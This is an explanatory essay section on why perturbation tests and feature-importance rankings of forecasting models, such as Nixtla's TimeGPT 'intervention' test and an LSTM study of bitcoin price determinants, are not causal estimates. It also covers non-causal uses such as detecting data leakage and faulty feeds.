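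Direct and total effects can have opposite signs. In data on Boston suburbs, Zhao and Hastie found that houses farther from the main centres of employment were more expensive. But in a random forest, increasing this distance while holding all other inputs fixed lowered the predicted price. Their explanation is that people pay more to live near work, all else being equal, but districts near the centre may have drawbacks such as more crime.

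Another of their examples shows why premise 4 still matters when the causal diagram is plausible. When three machine-learning methods were used to estimate the effect of a car's acceleration on its fuel economy, even the direction of the trend differed between them. Zhao and Hastie see such plots as a source of causal hypotheses and say the plots should not replace an experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

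### From "intervention" to "determinants"

The company Nixtla offers a perturbation test called "intervention" for TimeGPT, its pretrained forecasting model. According to the documentation page *Test forecast sensitivity*, the test replaces one input with its historical average, or with its most common value if the input is a category, and runs the forecast again. Nixtla tells users to treat the result as "a starting point for investigation, not a causal estimate". The test's name can suggest otherwise, because in causal inference an intervention is a change to the world.

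Nixtla's own example shows why the warning matters. The page includes the code that generates the artificial sales data, so we can work out the true effects. A promotion adds 16 units to daily demand, each unit of price subtracts 2.4, and each degree of temperature adds 0.55. The next table compares the average true effects during a promotion week with the differences Nixtla reports, both relative to the historical averages. The true effects of price and temperature are approximate because the code adds random noise to both inputs.

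| Input | True effect on demand | Reported change in forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | +13.5 | +1.00 |
| Price | −3.5 | −1.00 |
| Temperature | −1.7 | −0.63 |

The result has the right signs but the wrong sizes. A shop owner who took it as the effect of the promotion would underestimate that effect by a factor of more than 13, and would think that price mattered just as much as the promotion. One possible reason is that the promotions recur every 42 days, so TimeGPT may be able to use past sales to predict part of the increase.

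Other researchers use causal language more freely. In *Application of Machine Learning Models and Interpretability Techniques to Identify the Determinants*, a working paper from Spain's central bank, Carbó and Gorjón (2022) ask "which variables determine the price at which bitcoin is traded". They trained LSTMs to predict the daily price from 25 series and ranked the series by Shapley values in three periods. Mining difficulty, a measure of the computation needed to add a block of transactions, ranked first in the two periods up to 2018 but became irrelevant in 2021. Google searches for bitcoin rose from third place to first.

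Carbó and Gorjón left out the previous day's price, the most obvious input. Including it made the forecasts considerably better, but it also received most of the importance, which they considered uninformative. Without it, the model can use any series that follows the price level as a substitute. Mining difficulty is a likely candidate, because a high price attracts miners and more miners make mining harder. Searches may also rise because the price is in the news. The ranking could therefore partly reflect how well each input indicates the recent price, with the price causing changes in the input.

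The results are also less stable than a list of determinants suggests. In the last period, the typical error was 21 percent of the price, and moving the dates by more than two weeks could raise it to 38 percent. Carbó and Gorjón acknowledge that this could change the ranking. They call public attention the most important category in 2021, but in their own totals, economic variables account for 46 percent of the importance and attention for 34 percent.

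Their wording is sometimes weaker. They say in a footnote that they use "drivers", "factors" and "features" interchangeably, and elsewhere they describe their aim as finding which movements were compatible with those of the price. That description fits the evidence much better. Their advice that regulators should treat bitcoin as high-risk depends mainly on how hard it is to predict, which the forecast errors show without any causal claim. The journal version, Carbó and Gorjón (2024), *Determinants of the price of bitcoin*, still refers to variables that "influence" the price.

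*Explainable Deep Learning for Price-Trade Dynamics* (2026) describes a network trained on financial returns and trading volumes as a "structural discovery device". Economists often use "structural" to mean causal, but the paper mainly uses the network to suggest the form of a simpler model with explicit parameters. This use is reasonable because researchers can then test the simpler model on new data.

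### Uses that need no causal claim

Many practical questions concern only the forecaster, and a perturbation test can answer them without premises 4 and 5. One is whether the outcome has leaked into the inputs. If a programmer joins two tables with the dates off by one day, tomorrow's river level may appear among today's readings. The forecaster will then look extremely accurate, and shuffling that column will destroy its accuracy. If shuffling a column increases the error far more than specialists think possible, that is a good reason to check the dates.

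Perturbation can also reveal inputs that have stopped working. If a faulty data feed fills a column with one repeated number, shuffling the column changes nothing, but replacing it with a random walk may still change the forecast. A forecast that changes only in the second test suggests that the feed is faulty. If neither test changes the forecast, the network is probably ignoring the column. Before removing a series from a network in use, its operators can hold the series constant and measure the change in accuracy, which is the same change they would get by supplying that constant from then on.

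Fisher and colleagues mention two further uses, which are finding the inputs that need precise measurement and finding the situations in which a model may fail. *TimeSHAP* (2020) applies perturbations to a recurrent network that detects bank fraud, so that developers can debug it and fraud analysts can decide whether to follow its predictions. In account takeovers, the important events were an enrolment, then a login, then a transaction, a pattern that specialists recognised.

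Finding that a model implies something false about causes can be useful. Zhao and Hastie cite a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. The hospital had sent those patients straight to intensive care, where they received better treatment. Switching the asthma input on and off would reveal the pattern, and a doctor could then stop anyone from using the model to decide which patients to send home.
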